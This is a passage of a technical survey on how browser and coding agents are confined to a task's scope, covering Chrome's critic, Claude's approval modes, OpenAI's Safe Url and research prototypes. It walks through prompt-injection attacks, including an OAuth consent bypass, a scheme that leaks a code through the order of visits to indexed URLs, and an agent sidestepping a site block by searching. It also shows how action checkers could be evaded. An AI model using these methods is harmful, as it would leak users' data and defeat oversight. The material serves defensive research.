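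Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on an intermediary that connects many clients to one outside service under a single identifier. A user approves the intermediary once, and the outside service stores that approval in a cookie. An attacker then registers a client with the intermediary and sends the user a link. When the user's browser opens the link, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the intermediary sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker. An agent that follows such a link could complete the attack without approving anything.

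The recommended defence is for the intermediary to ask for consent separately for each client before it sends the browser on. Its consent page must show the client's name, the scopes and the return address. An agent should pass the same details to its user.

Passwords need the same separation. In RFC 9700, Lodderstedt and colleagues forbid an older form of OAuth in which the user gave the client a password to exchange for a token. They argue that even with a harmless client, this exposes the password in more places, and users get used to typing it into other programs. An agent that signs in with a password it found in the user's documents is also using the password directly, but without asking.

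A workable rule for the invoice task would let the agent continue an existing login at a site the user already uses, but require it to ask the user before making any new grant. The agent's browser can often distinguish these cases without a language model. The scopes usually appear in the address that sends the browser to the identity provider, and Dimova and colleagues collected them automatically from there. The browser could allow a request for basic identity data and stop at one for access to mail or files.

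Twitter's scopes did not appear in the address, so the researchers had to read them from the page. The details of structured requests may not appear there either. Because these requests are long and may contain private data, Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest sending them directly to the authorization server and putting only a reference in the browser's address. The browser would then have to ask the user or read the consent screen to find out what access the supplier had requested.

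## What deployed browser agents do

A browser could allow an ordinary login but stop at a request for access to the user's mail only if its maker builds in that check. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all offer agents that work on live websites, and they combine lists, models and questions to the user in different ways. The companies' own documents rarely give error rates, so they are better evidence of what the companies designed and intended than of how the agents actually behave.

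### Chrome's planner and critic

Chrome's agent, auto browse, runs on Google's Gemini models. One model, the planner, reads web pages and proposes the next action. Any page might contain planted instructions, so Google added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to screen the planner's proposals. According to Parker, the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If it rejects the action, the planner gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

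This isolation makes the critic hard to deceive, but it also limits the information it has. On the supplier's billing page, the button that opens the invoice may be next to the one that switches the account to electronic delivery. If the critic is told only that the agent plans to click somewhere on `www.supplier.example`, it can't tell the two buttons apart. The button's label would let it do so, but the page's author writes the label, and an attacker could write a misleading one. Parker says the critic sees no "unfiltered" web content, which leaves open how much filtered text it gets.

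When the planner proposes an origin, a related component called the gating function checks whether it is relevant to the task, again without seeing any web content. If it is, Chrome adds the origin to the session's read-only set or its read-and-act set. Google calls these Agent Origin Sets. The planner can use pages that the user has shared with it, but it can't add an origin by itself. So a model interprets the purpose of the task, and the browser enforces the result as a list of allowed origins.

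The check on a navigation depends on what caused it:

- If the planner chooses a new origin, a variant of the critic judges its relevance before Chrome opens it.
- If the model wrote the address itself, ordinary code also checks that the address is a known public one, because the model could have put private data in it.
- If a page moves to a new origin on its own, the same critic vets the move.

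Google's rule for page-started moves probably covers server redirects. If it does, the supplier can't widen the agent's scope to include `login.idp.example` just by redirecting there, but the redirect doesn't automatically fail either. The critic has to decide whether that host is related to fetching an invoice. This should be easy for Google's or Microsoft's login pages and harder for an obscure storage company. An attacker could also register a plausible name, such as `supplier-invoices.example`.

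Chrome also asks the user to confirm some steps. It uses a fixed list to recognize sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites, and asks before the agent opens one. It also asks before signing in with a password from Google Password Manager, and the model never gets direct access to stored passwords. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. A user who is already signed in at the identity provider might see none of these questions during the invoice task.

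### What has changed in Chrome

Because the first release had no read-only set, an agent that needed to read one PDF on `storage.example` would also get permission to click and type there.

Google launched auto browse in January 2026. That month, Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) described comparing prices on airline and hotel websites as a typical use. On December 4, McNeal's *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (2026) reported that Google had extended the feature from its two most expensive AI plans to a cheaper one in the United States and India.

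There is less public evidence about the read-only set. In *Future Mode Part 2*, an August article for business customers, Berschadski (2026) describes the critic and says that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to the task, but doesn't mention separate sets for reading and acting. One of the suggested uses is to have an agent sign in to several billing platforms, then collect and reconcile PDF invoices, which closely resembles the invoice task.

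The browser's source code (Chromium, 2025) contains the default settings for auto browse's checks. Google can change these for groups of users without releasing new code, so a particular user's settings may differ.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Check navigations between origins | on |
| Ask the user about sensitive sites, rather than just blocking them | on |
| Enforce a blocklist that Google updates | on |
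| Let the agent's tool requests implicitly allow new origins | on |
| Seek confirmation before navigating to a new origin | off |
| Treat a whole site, rather than each origin, as one unit | off |

According to comments in Chromium, confirmation for new origins normally comes from a Google server, and another setting would have the browser ask the user instead. The critic may run as part of this server check. With the defaults alone, the browser would check whether the invoice task's hosts were sensitive or blocked, but would not seek confirmation that `login.idp.example` was relevant. The setting for tool requests can also let the agent's own request widen the scope.

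A strict rule would break ordinary browsing because many sites still have old `http` links, which count as a different origin until the browser upgrades them to `https`. Chromium's check can therefore make an exception for such links. According to a comment in the code, rejecting them before the upgrade "would be too serious of an impediment".

The same code can hide frames from other sites in the screenshots sent to the model, but only in a screenshot system that is off by default. That fits what Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026. Besides their attack on ChatGPT Atlas, they found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for a similar theft if a prompt injection succeeded. They also found that some of the browsers' agents could read passwords that the page displayed only as dots.

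#### Agents that control Chrome from outside

Auto browse's checks don't necessarily apply to other companies' agents, which can control Chrome through WebDriver BiDi. This protocol was designed for automated software testing, where the program controlling the browser is trusted completely. According to Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026), Google engineers proposed a "restricted session" for agents in November. An agent would start with only default permissions and have to request any others. An access list would specify the origins the agent may visit, the commands it may send and the browser events it may receive, either everywhere or in certain tabs. The browser could mark the tabs the agent was using and let the user revoke its permissions or stop it.

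The proposal is at an early stage and is intended to work in other browsers too. It requires separate permissions for visiting a page and clicking on it. But if the agent may click on a page, the system can't distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes data, so the same permission would cover opening the invoice and changing the delivery setting.

### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, lets users decide how often the agent asks for approval. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In "Manually approve", the agent asks the user for approval. "Automatically approve" relies mainly on an automated safety check, and "Skip all approvals" uses neither user approval nor the safety check. The manual mode works differently in the extension's two side panels.

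In the classic panel, Claude responds to a request with a plan that lists the websites it intends to use and its approach. The user can approve the plan or ask for changes. After approval, Claude works independently on those sites but has to ask before using any other. This closely resembles the workflow South and colleagues proposed, in which a model translates a request into a list and the user reviews it.

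For the invoice, the plan would almost certainly list the supplier, but it would list the login service only if Claude could predict it. Otherwise, Claude would presumably stop at the redirect and ask about `login.idp.example`, and the user would have to judge an unfamiliar name halfway through the task. Listing the service in the plan would avoid that interruption, but the user would still have to recognize the name.

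The newer panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Its manual mode has no plan for the user to approve. Claude may ask a question or two about the request, then asks for permission before each action. The user can allow that action, allow everything on the website, or refuse. Allowing everything on the login service's website would get the agent through the login with fewer interruptions, but the permission would also cover most of the account settings there.

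The Cowork panel defaults to "Automatically approve." Anthropic has been moving subscribers to this panel, so for many users the default no longer includes a list of user-approved sites. Claude checks each action before taking it and blocks anything that looks unsafe. After a block, it looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. If the blocks continue, it goes back to asking about every step.

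Anthropic gives data theft and prompt injection as examples of what this check looks for, while Google's critic checks whether an action is relevant to the task. If Claude finds no PDF and switches the supplier's account to electronic delivery, a check for danger alone might allow the change because nobody has stolen data or planted instructions. A check for relevance might block the change, or might allow it as a way to get an invoice.

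The two checkers also differ in what they can see. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the automated check can see the latest screenshot, so it could read the labels on the two buttons, which Google's critic may not be able to do. But the screenshot also exposes the checker to any text an attacker has put on the page. Anthropic has another classifier that screens incoming content for planted instructions, so the checker's safety depends partly on that classifier and partly on its own ability to resist them.

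#### Permissions that stay separate

Even on a site the user has chosen to always allow, Claude must still ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. Anthropic's rule covers the kind of button that agents pressed in Hossen's experiments, provided Claude recognizes that the button grants access when it's labeled as something else.

The rules for granting authorizations, entering sensitive information and changing permission settings apply in every mode. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's description of "Skip all approvals", under which Claude doesn't pause to ask. The rules that apply in every mode don't include one for downloads, so it is unclear whether Claude would ask before saving the invoice in automatic mode.

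The two guides also have conflicting rules on entering sensitive data. The permissions guide allows Claude to do it with approval, but the safety guide prohibits it. Under either rule, Claude shouldn't use a password it found in the user's documents without asking. For legitimate logins, users can connect 1Password, a password manager that fills in passwords and one-time codes without showing them to Claude.

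Some actions, including purchases, creating accounts and permanent deletions, are off limits even if the user approves them. These limits are easy to understand, but they block legitimate tasks. If the supplier required a new account for its billing portal, the user would have to create it.

#### Lists for organizations

Administrators can restrict Claude's browser extension to an allowlist of sites or block specific sites, and users can't override a block. Anthropic recommends a restrictive allowlist for organizations that handle sensitive data, partly because Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and everything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. In organizations that have turned on settings for US health privacy law, the extension is off by default. If an owner turns it on, it can't open any site until the owner allows some or changes the default policy.

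Google has similar policies for auto browse, listed in *Gemini in Chrome* as `GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs` and `GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs`. Both companies rely mainly on interpretation for individual users and let organizations add literal lists. An administrator can write one list for many employees and tasks, but still has to find each service's login and storage hosts.

### OpenAI's test for public addresses

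Chrome checks whether an origin is relevant, while OpenAI's main published check on links tests whether the address could contain the user's private data. OpenAI considered allowing only well-known sites but rejected the idea, partly because users learn to ignore frequent warnings and partly because checking only the first domain would miss a redirect to an attacker's server.

OpenAI instead uses a crawler that finds public web pages without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. The agent may load an address automatically only if that exact address is in the crawler's index. Otherwise, the system prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

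An exact match against addresses the crawler has seen can work better than a list of trusted sites when a trusted site has an open redirect. Suppose an attacker persuades the agent to open `supplier.example/go?to=attacker.example` with the user's account number added at the end. A list that contains `supplier.example` would accept the address, but the exact match would fail because the crawler would not have seen the address with that account number.

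With this test, OpenAI aims only to stop the agent from quietly leaking private data through the web address. A public page can still contain false information or planted instructions. The test doesn't check whether the page is relevant to the task or limit what the agent does after opening it.

Even a public address can reveal something about the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a link to `example.com/car_search/London`. The crawler could easily have indexed that page, and the address contains nothing secret, but the agent's choice of London over other cities reveals to the car site where the user lives.

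An attacker could exploit this by publishing ten pages, `attacker.example/0` to `attacker.example/9`, and waiting for the crawler to index them. The attacker could then plant instructions elsewhere for the agent to open the pages that match the digits of a six-digit code in the user's email. Every address would pass an exact-match test, and the attacker could read the code from the order of the requests. With a million indexed pages, one request would be enough. Matching addresses alone wouldn't catch such a sequence, though other layers might, and OpenAI says it monitors for ways around its protections.

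The test also causes false alarms. Some sites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. A supplier has good reason to keep its billing portal out of search indexes. The invoice itself should never be in one, because exposing it would be worse for the supplier than a blocked agent. The PDF's address, which starts with `storage.example/supplier-files/`, should therefore fail the test.

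OpenAI's later *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the protection a little differently. The system, called Safe Url, detects when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, then either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. It also covers navigation in Atlas and in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long searches. Under this description, a private address need not cause a warning if it contains nothing from the conversation, which would make the invoice task easier.

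OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so their employer also sets a maximum refund. Safe Url is likewise meant to limit the damage even when someone has deceived the model. A fixed limit is most useful where the harmful action is easy to define, such as sending private data to a stranger. It's harder to define a limit that would catch an unwanted change to a billing setting.

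### A browser that can't sign in

OpenAI also avoided the login problem in ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer. At launch, the browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*.

An agent without a login can't read the user's mail, change a billing setting or approve a third party's access to an account. This limit is sensible for research on public pages, but it excludes much of the work people would want to delegate, including the invoice collection that Google suggests to its business customers.

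The Cloud browser cryptographically signs its requests so that a website can verify that they come from ChatGPT. The allowlist in the document's title is the website's list of automated visitors to admit. A site's CDN or firewall can therefore block an agent even when the user has permitted the visit.

Such signatures could eventually help sites limit what an agent may do. When an agent works in the user's signed-in browser, the supplier may be unable to tell its clicks from the user's. If the agent identified itself with a signature, the supplier could let it open invoices but require the user to change settings in person. As with OAuth, the service that interprets the action would enforce the limit. HUMAN, a company that filters automated traffic, already lets sites manage permissions for ChatGPT's agent.

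### The invoice in each product

The table assumes the user is already signed in at the identity provider, except in the Cloud browser, which has no login. Entries marked † are inferences from the documented rules.

| Action | Chrome, full design | Claude, classic panel, approved plan | Claude, Cowork panel, automatic | ChatGPT Cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the supplier's site | critic judges relevance | allowed if the plan names the site | safety check | allowed if the address is public† |
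| Pass through the login service | critic judges relevance† | asks if the plan omits it† | safety check† | can't sign in |
| Load files from the CDN | loads without a separate check† | loads without a separate check† | loads without a separate check† | loads for public pages† |
| Download the PDF | critic judges the storage host† | asks first | safety check, may also ask† | can't reach it† |
| Use a password found in a file | critic may reject it† | asks or refuses | asks or refuses | can't sign in |
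| Switch to electronic delivery | depends on the critic† | should ask if the plan omits it† | may pass† | can't reach it† |

The published rules for these products mainly cover the pages an agent opens and what it does there, so none of them requires the user to list `static.cdn.example`. This avoids most of the breakage that strict site lists cause. The login is still a problem for the classic panel, and the delivery setting is the most uncertain case for every agent that can reach it.

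The outcome in that row also depends on how the model understands the task. Since 2025, OpenAI has used its Model Spec to instruct its models to act within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers which subgoals they may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when they must stop to ask. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to stay within what people have asked and authorized it to do. Anthropic also warns against motivated reasoning when Claude meets an obstacle, such as a denied permission, and says that Claude may report that it can't do the task as specified. Under either document, an agent that finds no PDF should tell the user and perhaps offer to change the delivery setting. However, these are aims for training, and no program enforces them when the agent is about to click.

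### What the makers have measured

Anthropic reports that prompt injection attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time against a configuration with Claude Opus 4.8. Its internal test combined attack techniques already known to work, and the company warns that new kinds of attack could succeed. The figure doesn't measure how often Claude goes too far without an attacker or blocks something the user wanted. Anthropic has published error rates for a checker that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code, its programming agent.

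In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT in which an email claimed that the assistant had full authorization to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". OpenAI says the attack worked in half of the tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process. That request was broad enough for submitting the details to look like part of the task. OpenAI says that most attacks of this kind fail because the model refuses, but it gives no overall success rate.

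Google tests auto browse on automatically generated malicious sites and uses the attack success rate to judge changes to the software. Parker gives no figures for that rate. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

False blocks are harder to measure because someone has to decide which refusals were wrong. Google expected some, and Parker says the company simplified the first release because it needed to see how the limits affected real tasks. Chromium has a "dark launch" setting for this purpose, which is off by default. It sends new origins to Google's server for a decision but, like CSP's trial mode, only logs the result. If reviewers compared the logged refusals with what users had asked for, they could estimate how often the check would block a login or storage host that a task needed.

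## Prototypes that turn a request into an enforceable scope

Google's critic judges each new origin during the task. Several research systems instead interpret the request once, before the agent opens any page, and ordinary software enforces the result. PAuth does this at services that offer an API. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to ordinary websites with ceLLMate, a Chrome extension that checks the HTTP requests the agent's browser sends.

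### Requests instead of clicks

Sensible rules about an agent's clicks, keystrokes or page loads are hard to write. Meng and colleagues imagine a rule that lets the agent click only at the point (246, 1023). Depending on the page, a click there might open an email or delete it.

Blocking page loads doesn't work well either. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers barred an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, a discussion site. The agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. The researchers don't report how often this happened, but even one case shows that a site list fails if it covers only the tool for opening addresses. The list has to apply to every navigation.

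When a click changes something on a website, the browser normally sends a request to the site's server, and that request is easier to interpret than the click. On GitLab, which hosts software projects, a POST request (one that submits data) to `gitlab.com/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button or script sent it. On the supplier's billing page, opening the invoice sends a different request from switching to electronic delivery.

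A host list can't distinguish between requests to the same host. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a test system for coding agents that gives each task its own list of domains, but its proxy can inspect only a connection's destination, not its contents.

### From the user's words to a policy

To interpret requests, ceLLMate needs an agent sitemap, a file in which the site names each request that matters for security. The supplier's might include these entries:

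| Request | Named action |
|---|---|
| GET `www.supplier.example/billing` | ViewInvoices |
| POST `www.supplier.example/billing/pay` | PayInvoice |
| POST `www.supplier.example/billing/delivery` | ChangeDelivery |

The site's developers, or someone else the user trusts, then write policies that allow an action, deny it or attach a condition. One sample policy for Amazon allows an order only if the total is below a set amount. The order request doesn't contain the total, so the extension reads it from the checkout page. An agent with a $50 limit could still place two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count requests and block any after the first.

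A language model chooses among these policies in two steps:

1. It reads the user's task and lists the sites that the task names.
2. For each site, it reads the task and the site's policies, and picks the smallest set that is sufficient.

Neither step gives the model any web pages, so text planted on a page can't affect its choice. The second step works only if, whenever two of the site's policies cover the same action, one is clearly narrower than the other. Otherwise, "smallest" has no definite meaning.

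The user then sees the chosen policies in a dialog, with descriptions and any amounts, and can change them before approving. After approval, the policies stay fixed unless the user edits them.

This resembles the workflow that South and colleagues proposed, except that the model picks from existing rules instead of writing new ones. It should also be easier to review, because a user who has never heard of `login.idp.example` can still see that a task to fetch an invoice doesn't need "change delivery method".

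### The CDN and the login

Each site's developers also supply a list of outside hosts that its pages need. Amazon's sample list includes `m.media-amazon.com`, which serves images. With a similar list from the supplier, the billing page could load its files from `static.cdn.example` without the user or the model having to identify the host. This is a good solution for step 5 of the invoice task because the supplier chose the CDN and will know if it changes.

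But a site may list domains that the user would consider unnecessary. Amazon's sample list also includes `*.amazon-adsystem.com`, an advertising domain. The sample entries cover whole hosts, so if the supplier lists `storage.example` in the same way, the agent may also be able to reach other customers' folders.

The login is harder because the instructions for the first step tell the model not to infer sites beyond those in the task. "Fetch the latest invoice from `supplier.example`" should therefore produce only the supplier's site. ceLLMate blocks unrelated sites by default, so it would probably block `login.idp.example`. The supplier could add the login service to its list of outside hosts, but that might also give the agent access to the account settings there. None of the experiments isolates redirects or third-party sign-in, so it is unclear how well ceLLMate would handle either.

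Hossen tested a related defence for requests to grant access to an account. Before the agent starts, the service receives an "authority envelope" listing exactly what the task authorizes, such as one client's access to one account. The service rejects any request outside it. In 70 attack runs, the agents still tried to complete the unauthorized action, and the service refused every time. In 73 control runs where the user's task named the action, the action always succeeded.

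A written instruction was much less effective than the envelope. When Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize a grant, 7 of 10 attacks on the consent page still succeeded. The envelope also caught a subtler error, in which the task authorized access to one account, the page asked for another, and Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong one in all five runs. These tests had no login step, and the defence depends on someone giving the service a correct envelope.

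### How accurately models chose

Meng and colleagues tested the first step on tasks that named up to three sites. The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Sites named | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 132 of 136 | 131 of 136 | 135 of 136 |
| One | 205 of 205 | 205 of 205 | 191 of 205 |
| Two | 203 of 205 | 205 of 205 | 205 of 205 |
| Three | 204 of 205 | 205 of 205 | 205 of 205 |

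For tasks that named at least one site, accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 100%. The most common error was leaving out a site, which blocks the task but gives the agent no extra access.

The paper's text gives the number of tasks with no named site as 132, but its table gives 136. The table is more likely to be right, because GPT-5.1 answered 135 of these tasks correctly. The 132 may be a slip, since it is also the number Claude answered correctly.

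On those tasks the right answer was an empty list, so an error would give the agent access to a site the user hadn't named. Models often chose `sony.com` when asked to post a question on a Sony television's product page, although the user could have meant a shop's site. The confirmation dialog gives the user a chance to catch such errors.

The second step used 209 shopping, travel and version-control tasks. Each model chose exactly the right policies in more than 94% of the tasks in every category. Overall, Claude was right on 207 tasks, Gemini on 204 and GPT-5.1 on 201. In one error, a model confused a wish list with a shopping cart, apparently because the task mentioned a maximum price. Filling in amounts was harder. On 32 shopping tasks with amounts, the models got both the policies and the amounts right on 26 to 31.

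Newer models would probably do even better, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers rewrote the tasks to include realistic constraints and refer naturally to the site, and wrote the policies themselves.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) asked models to predict which of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending outside email, an office task needs. The results were less favourable. The table gives the share of 100 test tasks with each kind of error.

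| Model | Granted something unnecessary | Left out something necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained for this job | 23% | 21% |

Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must leave out necessary permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met that standard at any setting. Both are much smaller than the models Meng and colleagues used, which may explain part of the gap. Broad permissions like "read a database" may also be harder to match to a task than policies written for one site.

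Noyan also estimated that if a fixed allowlist handled outside email instead of the RoBERTa model, the share of tasks missing a permission would fall from 21% to 18%, and precision would rise slightly. The estimate supports using literal rules for the parts of a task that a model judges badly.

### What ceLLMate blocked

To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote a sitemap of 51 GitLab actions by hand and took two user tasks from an existing benchmark, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. They wrote scripts that carried out 12 attacker goals directly, as a completely compromised agent might, rather than planting text to fool an agent. The goals included stealing access tokens, deleting projects and adding the attacker as a collaborator.

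ceLLMate blocked all 12. Each attack required an action that the policy didn't allow, so this is good evidence that the extension enforces its policies, but not that the policies will cover the attacks people actually face. The benchmark also has attacks on Reddit that post harmful comments. The researchers left these out because the user's task permits posting comments and ceLLMate doesn't judge what a comment contains.

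The ceLLMate evaluation also didn't measure how often an agent finishes its own task with the extension running, so there is no end-to-end false-block rate. In a test of delay, a series of 11 page navigations took 13.9 seconds without ceLLMate, 7.25% longer with a sitemap of 100 entries and 15% longer with 300. An agent usually spends more time waiting for its language model than this added delay.

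The design has other gaps. ceLLMate refuses "purchase a coffee maker" because the request doesn't name a shop. This is safe, but a user who wants to compare prices has to list the shops, and so still has to do part of the work of writing a site list. If the sitemap omits an action, the agent keeps the access it would have had without ceLLMate, so the delivery setting is unprotected if the supplier forgets to include it. The extension also doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which many sites use for live updates.

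Permitted actions can do harm even within one site. *SPIDES* (2026), which tracks how information moves through a browser agent, includes an attack in which a private message contains instructions to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile on the same social network. The system's rule permitted this because both fields belonged to the same origin. If the user's task included editing the profile, ceLLMate would probably permit it too. In another task from the same tests, the agent had to compare a discount on one site with the normal price on another. This is harmless, but it requires carrying the product's name from one origin to the other.

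### Rules prepared for likely intents

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, a system in which the rule for a risky action depends on why the user wants it. CSAgent covers agents that call programs, type commands or operate phone apps. For each risky action, developers predict the reasons a user might have and prepare a separate rule for each one.

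For example, if the user wants to clear out temporary files, the agent may delete a file only if it is in a temporary folder and old enough. If the user wants to remove one particular file, the agent may delete it only if the request names it and it is not essential to the system.

When a request arrives, a language model picks the matching reasons from the prepared list and extracts details such as a recipient's name. This takes one extra model call per task. Ordinary code then checks each action against the rule. If nothing matches, CSAgent asks the user or tells the agent to plan again. For the invoice, a developer might prepare "stop paper mail" as a reason for changing the delivery setting. A request to fetch an invoice wouldn't match that reason, so the change would need the user's approval.

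One argument for preparing rules in advance is consistency. When Gong and colleagues had a model generate rules for the same function several times, the rules had an average similarity of only 0.76, even with the model's randomness set to zero. Prepared rules are the same for every user, and developers can correct them.

But CSAgent needs many rules, about 150 for each phone app in the tests. Its tools draft them from documentation or, for apps with buttons, from the source code, and developers can revise the drafts. Gong and colleagues think the method can extend to websites, though they expect it to be less effective there. Outsiders rarely have a site's full source code, so the site's own developers would probably have to prepare the rules.

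On the AgentDojo benchmark, CSAgent reduced successful attacks from 47% to 2%. On two other benchmarks, where the researchers paired requests with actions that didn't fit them, it let through 0.1% and 1.2% of those actions. The researchers report that 99.36% were blocked overall, but they used a geometric mean of the three rates, which is pulled towards the lowest one. An ordinary average gives 98.9%.

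CSAgent's protection reduced task completion more than the headline loss of 9.33% suggests. On AgentDojo under attack, agents completed 35% of users' tasks with CSAgent and 54% without it. Many of those tasks take details from email or web pages, which CSAgent treated as untrusted. An agent asked to pay a bill that arrived by email would have the same problem. However, the tests ended a task at the first refusal, whereas a real user could have approved the action and let the agent continue.

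Gong and colleagues also prove that CSAgent never executes an unsafe action, but they define a conditionally safe action as one that satisfies its rule. Like the earlier proofs about intent, this one doesn't show that the rule is right.

### Granting access during the task

In the demonstrations of *AC4A*, the agent starts with no permissions and the user adds them as the agent runs into limits. The system doesn't predict what a task will need. Each permission combines an action with a resource, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Before the agent sees a web page, the system puts a dark box over anything the agent lacks permission for. After the user granted access to June in Outlook, the agent could read that month, but July and the controls for adding an event stayed covered. The system could cover the delivery setting on the supplier's page in the same way while the agent looked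 at invoices.

The user chooses what happens when the agent meets a limit:

| Mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the permission |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way around the blocked resource or asks how to proceed |
| Infer | A model drafts the missing permission and the user approves it |
| YOLO | A model drafts the permission and the system grants it automatically |

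In YOLO mode, the system enforces hardly any scope and only logs what the agent needed. Its developers recommend the mode only for experiments or when a log is enough.

The AC4A paper demonstrates its system on a tic-tac-toe game and a trip that involved a calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. The forbidden requests were triggered on purpose and the paper reports no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism can work but not how many interruptions a user should expect.

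Someone also has to write a file that connects page elements to permissions. The developers wrote one for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but such files break easily. The sample file identifies calendar entries by the class name `ZlutZ`, which Microsoft could change at any time. Elements the file doesn't list stay visible, so an outdated file may expose something it used to hide. The developers consider this upkeep the system's main practical limitation. Permissions last until the user removes them. Permission to edit one event would also let the agent delete another on the same date.

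### Resources acquired along the way

A permitted request can return something that itself grants access, as with the invoice's download link. The request may be within scope even if the link opens every invoice in the folder.

In their September 2026 proposal to quarantine such results, Zhu and Wang prove that if two identical transactions can return resources with different powers, one acceptable and one not, no rule that sees only the transaction can decide both correctly. Their system therefore makes a second decision after the resource arrives:

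1. It sends the agent's request and puts whatever comes back in a vault that the agent can't open.
2. It finds out from the provider what the new resource can do.
3. If this fits the task's limits, it gives the agent a handle, which stands in for the resource without revealing any password or key.
4. It checks again each time the agent uses the handle and issues a permit that works once.

The limits apply to the total of what the agent has acquired. For example, if a task allowed one helper program, an agent couldn't get around this by registering four free ones under different names. A spending limit wouldn't prevent that, because the helpers cost nothing.

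Zhu and Wang discuss credentials, cloud servers, accounts and other agents, but the same steps would also work for a download link. The system would hold the link, check that it opens one file and expires soon, and fetch the PDF for the agent. The storage company would have to let the system check what a link permits.

In tests of the rules, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test using Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized request to start a container. The researchers specified these cases themselves, so the results mainly show that the software follows its rules.

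The system would take a lot of work to deploy. Every acquisition has to pass through a trusted intermediary, and someone has to write software that interprets each provider's resources. Zhu and Wang examined 32 items from five existing sources and found that none supplied all the necessary information by itself.

### Limits that the site publishes

Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, ask less of everyone. They propose that a site publish a file called `agent-permissions.json`, much as sites use `robots.txt` to tell search engines which pages to avoid. The file can contain rules for parts of a page, guidelines in plain language and links to APIs that the site would prefer agents to use. The supplier could write this rule:

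```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#delivery-setting",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

An agent that follows the rule can change the delivery setting only after a person confirms. The supplier doesn't need to know what the agent was asked to do, and no model has to determine whether a request to fetch an invoice also permits stopping the paper copies. The agent could also follow the API link to an interface with OAuth scopes, where it wouldn't need the billing page.

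Compliance is voluntary, but Marro and colleagues expect the makers of agent software to cooperate because sites could then admit agents that follow the rules and block the rest. They think the file will appeal less to sites that depend on advertising. They have written a program that generates the file from a site owner's instructions and a library that checks the file's rules before an agent clicks, but they report no measurements of either.

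A site may also use the file against the user's interests, for example by forbidding agents to cancel a subscription, and an attacker's site can publish any file. If the agent's software treats the page rules only as extra restrictions, a hostile file can block the agent but can't widen its scope, by the intersection argument. The plain-language guidelines are riskier because they go to the model and could contain planted instructions. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat them as untrusted text, like anything else on the site.

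## Experiments on checkers that judge actions against the user's intent

A published rule file helps only on sites that have one. On other sites, something has to judge whether an action fits the user's request, and several products use a permission checker to do this. The best measurements of these checkers come from coding agents, which run commands on the user's computer and on company servers.

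### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this partly to approval fatigue and introduces auto mode, in which a checker handles approvals instead of the user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan.

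Some actions never reach the checker. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely and edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the checker.

The checker receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve an action, and it removes the results of tool calls because planted instructions would appear there. This also means that if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the checker can't determine whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up.

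The check has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to err towards blocking. Any action it clears runs immediately. If the model flags an action, it looks at the same information again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

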